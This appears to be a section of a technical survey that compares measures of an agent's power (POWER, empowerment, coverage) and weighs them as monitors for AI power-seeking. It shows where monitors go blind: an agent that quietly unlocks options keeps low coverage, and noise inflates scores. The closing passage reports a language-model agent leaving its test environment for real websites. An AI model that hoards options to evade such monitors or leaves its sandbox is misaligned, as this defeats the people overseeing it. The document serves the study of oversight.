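Suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. If it can stay in the first state but can visit the second only every other step, its POWER is 0.59 at $\gamma = 0.9$. In the hall with four doors, an agent's POWER is 4/5 if it chooses the door and 1/2 if the wind pushes it through a random one.

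Turner and colleagues compare POWER with empowerment and object that empowerment depends on an arbitrary horizon. In some worlds, empowerment does not converge as the horizon grows. One example is a hub with eight rooms, where each room leads only back to the hub and the agent must move at every step. Starting from the hub, the agent can be in any room after an odd number of steps, so its empowerment is 3 bits, but it is always back at the hub after an even number, so its empowerment is 0. The random clock that Ji and colleagues use avoids this problem by averaging over odd and even steps. Empowerment then approaches 1.5 bits as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

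The random clock doesn't address their other objection, which is about successive choices. Suppose an agent in a building has two rooms to choose from on Monday and two more on Tuesday. In one version, Monday's choice fixes Tuesday's room. In the other, the agent chooses freely on both days. Each day's choice is worth 1 bit in both versions, so empowerment over any single moment is the same, as is the highest coverage the agent could achieve. POWER is higher for the free agent because it can collect the better reward on each day. With the same random rewards, it earns 1.33 on average over the two days, against 1.23 for the other agent. Turner and colleagues mention a possible repair, measuring how much the actions determine the whole path. The free agent would then have 2 bits and the other agent 1.

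POWER can overstate an agent's control because it counts policies the agent has no realistic way to find. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that the buyer has the power to win. In Turner and colleagues' formal version, an agent can end up in any of five states, but it can reach two of them only by finding two particular actions among an astronomically large number. If the agent knows every action, its POWER is 5/6, the average of the best of five draws. If it has found only the three easy states, it can average at most 3/4, and if it acts at random, it averages 1/2. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the policies the agent knows. Potential empowerment has the same weakness, since its value for this agent is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits even if the agent could never find two of the five states.

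### Four requirements for a measure of power

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, needed a measure of power for a different problem. An AI system can only give advice, but the person who receives it follows more and more of it, so the system gains influence and the person loses control. Oberman asks four things of a measure:

- It should not depend on an assumed distribution of reward functions, because the person has one particular set of goals.
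- It should measure steering and not luck, meaning the ability to make outcomes different and not how good the outcomes already happen to be.
- It should be zero when the advice has no effect, and should equal the power of an agent acting directly when the person follows all of it.
- A drop in it should translate into a loss for the person, in terms of what they could have attained.

According to Oberman, POWER fails the first two. It needs a distribution of rewards, and critics of Turner and colleagues' theorems say that the results depend heavily on this assumption. It also gives a high score to a state where rewards arrive whatever the agent does. This second objection is weaker when every state's reward comes from the same distribution, because luck then contributes the same amount everywhere (1/2 in the examples above) and can be subtracted. The remainder is close to the gain in the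 adaptation theorem.

Empowerment meets the first two requirements but fails the last. If someone locks four of a person's eight rooms, the person loses 1 bit of empowerment, whether or not their bed is in one of the four.

Coverage fails that requirement for the same reason, but it meets the first because it needs no rewards. It does not depend on how valuable the states are, so it avoids the kind of luck that inflates POWER. But it counts variety produced by luck, which involves no more steering. It can also be above zero when an agent's choices have no effect, as with the drifter on the ring, which has 3 bits of coverage.

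### What the highest coverage proves

Coverage can still prove something if one asks for the highest value an agent could achieve. Let $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ again be the set of visitation distributions that the agent's policies can produce from $s_0$, and let

$$C(s_0) = \max_{d\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)} H(d).$$

For any set of skills, with $d$ the average of the skills' distributions $d_z$,

$$I(Z;S_+) = H(d) - \sum_z p(z)\,H(d_z) \;\le\; H(d) \;\le\; C(s_0).$$

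The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative. The second holds because a single policy can produce the average $d$, by the lemma that Hazan and colleagues cite. Both inequalities hold for every set of skills, including the best one, so potential empowerment can't exceed $C(s_0)$.

A low maximum therefore means that the agent has little control. An agent locked in a cell of nine squares has at most $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits of control over its position, whatever its skills and however long it has. But a high maximum doesn't show that an agent has much control, since the drifter's maximum is 3 bits.

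The bound is exact when the world is deterministic and the state is read after a fixed number of steps. The agent can then pick one action sequence for each reachable state and choose evenly among them, so the highest coverage and the empowerment both equal the logarithm of the number of reachable states. With noise, the empowerment falls below the highest coverage. On the ring where the wind replaces half the moves, the highest one-step coverage is 1.58 bits and the empowerment is 0.33 bits.

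Oberman also compares states without using a score. One state gives at least as much power as another if the agent can produce from the first every visitation distribution that it can produce from the second. Any score that can't fall when the set of distributions grows will rank the two states the same way or give them equal values. Potential empowerment and the highest attainable coverage are both such scores.

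Low coverage doesn't prove that an agent has little control, because it describes only the policy the agent followed, not the others it might have followed. Using a trained explorer doesn't solve this, because it may fall short of the maximum coverage. In the CIG experiments, APT never got beyond the area around the start of the robot maze, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the robot couldn't leave that area. Proving that an agent has little control requires a limit that no policy can exceed, such as the number of squares inside a locked wall.

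### Eight rooms and eight doors

Using achieved coverage as a measure of power leads to two opposite errors. One is overestimating power. A monitor based only on coverage would flag the drifter, whose 3 bits of coverage all come from the wind.

The other error, in which coverage understates power, is more worrying. Suppose an agent is at a hub with eight open doors and can stay there or walk into any of the rooms, but it stays. Its coverage is 0 bits, but it could be in any of nine places one step later, so its potential empowerment is $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. Now suppose the doors were locked at first and the agent opened them one by one without leaving the hub. In the table, each number of open doors is a separate world, with the same random rewards as before.

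| Open doors | Coverage of an agent that stays | Highest coverage one step later | Potential empowerment, one step | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 0.90 |

An agent that gathers options without using them has low position coverage, so it looks harmless by that measure. SEE's seeking policy did something similar when it walked the ant to the centre of its arena and kept it there. Including the locks in the state helps only while the agent is opening doors. Once it has finished, its state stops changing and its long-run coverage falls to zero.

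Effective empowerment misses the stored options too. If the agent would stay at the hub whatever label it received, the label carries no information about where the agent goes. Only a measure of what the agent could do, such as the highest coverage it could achieve from the hub, distinguishes a locked hub from an open one.

In this world the highest coverage equals the potential empowerment, but only because the table uses the position exactly one step later. With the random clock and $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest coverage stays at 3.17 bits but the potential empowerment falls to 2.72 bits, because an agent heading for a room spends the first moment at the hub.

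### An early dispute over counting futures

In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour could arise from a "causal entropic force", which pushes a system toward states with a greater variety of possible futures. In their simulations, the force balanced a pole and produced something like tool use. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, Canessa (2013) called the claim that such behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

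Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, made a more specific objection. Suppose a system moves in discrete steps, and each step adds Gaussian noise to a movement that depends on the current state. The entropy of the whole path is then a sum of one term per step, and each term depends only on the size of the noise. For an object on a line with noise variance $\sigma^2$, a path of $n$ steps has entropy

$$\frac n2\log_2(2\pi e\,\sigma^2),$$

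wherever the path starts. If the noise is the same everywhere, no starting point has more path entropy than another, so there is no force. Kappen says that the published examples are of this kind, and concludes that path entropy can't explain the behaviour in them.

If the noise varies by location, the force points toward the noisiest area. Path entropy is 1.95 bits per step higher where the noise variance is 15 than where it is 1, but the agent has no more control there.

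Kappen's argument has limits. In continuous time, path entropy becomes infinite, so one has to compare the system with a second set of dynamics. That comparison might produce a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify the second set. Absorbing walls could also make the entropy depend on position, though the walls in Wissner-Gross and Freer's model are elastic. The argument also doesn't cover systems that are partly hidden. Kappen thinks hidden parts might explain the tool use but not the balanced pole.

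*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the principle as assigning equal probability to every available path. The number of paths is a reasonable measure of an agent's options if the agent can choose among them, as in a deterministic world. When noise determines the path, as in Kappen's equations, the number measures only how unpredictable the world is.

### Helping a person whose goal is unknown

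The same confusion can arise with machines designed to increase a person's power. A machine can clear obstacles out of someone's way without being given that person's goal, and several methods reward it for giving the person more possible futures. Calculating empowerment exactly takes a lot of computation, so some of these methods use a score that takes less.

In *AvE* (2020), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues score a situation by simulating ten runs with random actions and taking the variance of the final states. They tested this score in the video game Lunar Lander, with a player steering a spacecraft onto a landing site and a copilot, which couldn't see the site, adjusting the controls. Twenty people landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% with one that also received this score as a bonus. The second copilot steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer. With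 too much weight on the bonus, however, the copilot tended to hover. Like the agent at the hub, it kept options open but prevented the player from using them to land.

Noise inflates this score. On the line, where the agent pushes with power $P$ against noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the endpoints have variance $P+\sigma^2$, so a helper could raise the score by taking the person somewhere windier. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and say their score assumes noise that is weak and the same everywhere.

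The noise must be weak as well as uniform. Uniform noise adds the same amount to every score, so it leaves the true ranking unchanged, but strong noise makes that ranking hard to detect from ten runs. Suppose the person's power is 1 in one place and 2 in another. Without noise, ten runs from each place put them in the right order about 84% of the time. With noise of variance 15 in both places, ten runs from each put them in the right order only slightly more than half the time.

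Even without noise, variance can be a misleading measure of how much choice an agent has. Two possible positions 20 metres apart have a variance of 100 and offer 1 bit of choice, while 21 positions spaced evenly over the same stretch have a variance of 37 and offer 4.4 bits.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn just by watching a "leader". The helper tries to increase the leader's choice, which they measure in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after $n$ steps, entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, and immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

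Entropic choice equals the information the leader's actions carry about the state, plus the entropy that remains once the actions are known. Coverage splits the same way, and the remaining entropy is zero in a deterministic world. Entropic choice is used despite this extra term because computing another agent's empowerment requires a simulator and a list of the actions that agent could take.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards the helper for the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state. One step on the ring shows how wind affects the scores. The person either picks left, stay and right equally often or always tries to stay, and the wind either has no effect or determines every move.

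| Score | Person varies moves, no wind | Person varies moves, wind decides | Person tries to stay, wind decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of endpoints under random actions | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Discrete choice | 3 states | 3 states | 3 states |
| Entropic choice | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Immediate choice | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Mutual information | 1.58 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

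Of the five measures, only mutual information falls when the person loses control. Immediate choice is unaffected by the wind, but it counts moves that have no effect. Discrete choice is the most fragile, because a gust that moves the person once in a million steps adds as many states to the count as an open door does.

Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the leader's entropy given the helper's actions, so the helper gains nothing by moving at random. But the helper can still raise that entropy by triggering randomness in the environment. If pressing a button sent the leader to one of 256 rooms at random, the leader's position would have 8 bits of entropy even for someone who knew about the press. A helper maximising entropic choice might press the button at every step, and the leader would never get to choose a room.

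Scores that are easy to compute are a reasonable stand-in for power when there is little noise, as is the case in many worlds. If a person on a grid moves in the intended direction 99% of the time and otherwise in one of the other three, noise adds less than 0.1 bits per step to a score of up to 2. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that their helper did about as well as helpers trained to cooperate, and sometimes better. But a helper that maximises a score will look for the places where the score is wrong, so noise has to be low everywhere the helper can take the person, not just on average.

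Experiments in Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, favour mutual information, though they don't test noise. Myers and colleagues paired each helper with a simulated person who imitated human players:

| Kitchen | Mutual information | Variance of endpoints (AvE) | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

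The helper that used variance scored below the random one in all three kitchens. Myers and colleagues attribute this to the size of the state space, which seems plausible, since ten random runs reveal little about a complicated kitchen.

But their score has the same weakness as effective empowerment. It depends on what the person currently does, so opening doors for someone who always stays at the hub doesn't raise it. Myers and colleagues see this dependence as an advantage because it directs help toward places the person wants to reach. They also warn that empowering people can conflict with their goals. For example, a couple who have a child can take fewer kinds of holiday, but a helper shouldn't discourage them from having the child.

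### A password and the wrong website

Song and colleagues adapted this method to language models, and their estimator is probably the closest thing to a working monitor for power. It trains two scores on records of an agent's behaviour. One measures how well the current observation and action predict a later observation, and the other measures how well the current observation alone predicts it. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action reveals about the future.

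In a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where exact values can be calculated, the estimates ranked states nearly as the exact values did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When a language model rephrased each description of the grid, the trained estimator was off by 0.05 bits, while an estimate based on counting identical texts was off by 0.30 bits.

The score depends on how an agent behaves as well as on the actions available to it. When Song and colleagues stopped asking a model to reason step by step in the grid world, its score fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the available moves had not changed.

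On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task performance across 16 combinations of model and website, compared with 0.16 for visitation entropy and −0.04 for state coverage. This is weak evidence for empowerment, because with only 16 points, unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least as strong as 0.39 about one time in seven.

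In a more telling test, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. Entering valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, and entering invalid ones scored −0.09. (The negative score is an estimation error, since true mutual information can't be negative.) Most of the evidence comes from the passwords, because the difference for usernames alone was not statistically significant.

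Logging in is much like unlocking the doors at the hub, and the estimator identified the login without any built-in information about the importance of passwords. Coverage would barely change at login, and would rise afterwards only if the agent browsed.

But the estimator scores an action by how far its consequences differ from what usually happens at that point, not by how many pages lie behind the login. If an agent typed the right password a quarter of the time and this was the only way to reach the next page, an exact calculation would score that action at 2 bits, even if the page were blank. If the agent logged in and then did nothing, its later steps would add nothing to the score, however much it could now do.

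The estimator also gave a high score to Qwen2.5-32B, which did poorly on the tasks in WebArena's copy of Reddit. In 43 of 106 runs, the model had left the test environment for outside websites, most often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat the score as inflated because the browsing didn't help with the tasks. That is fair if the score is supposed to measure ability at the tasks, but someone monitoring power should catch an agent that leaves its test environment, even by mistake. Detecting this required checking the addresses the model had visited, not just the score, since GPT-4o also scored high on the same site by doing the tasks well.
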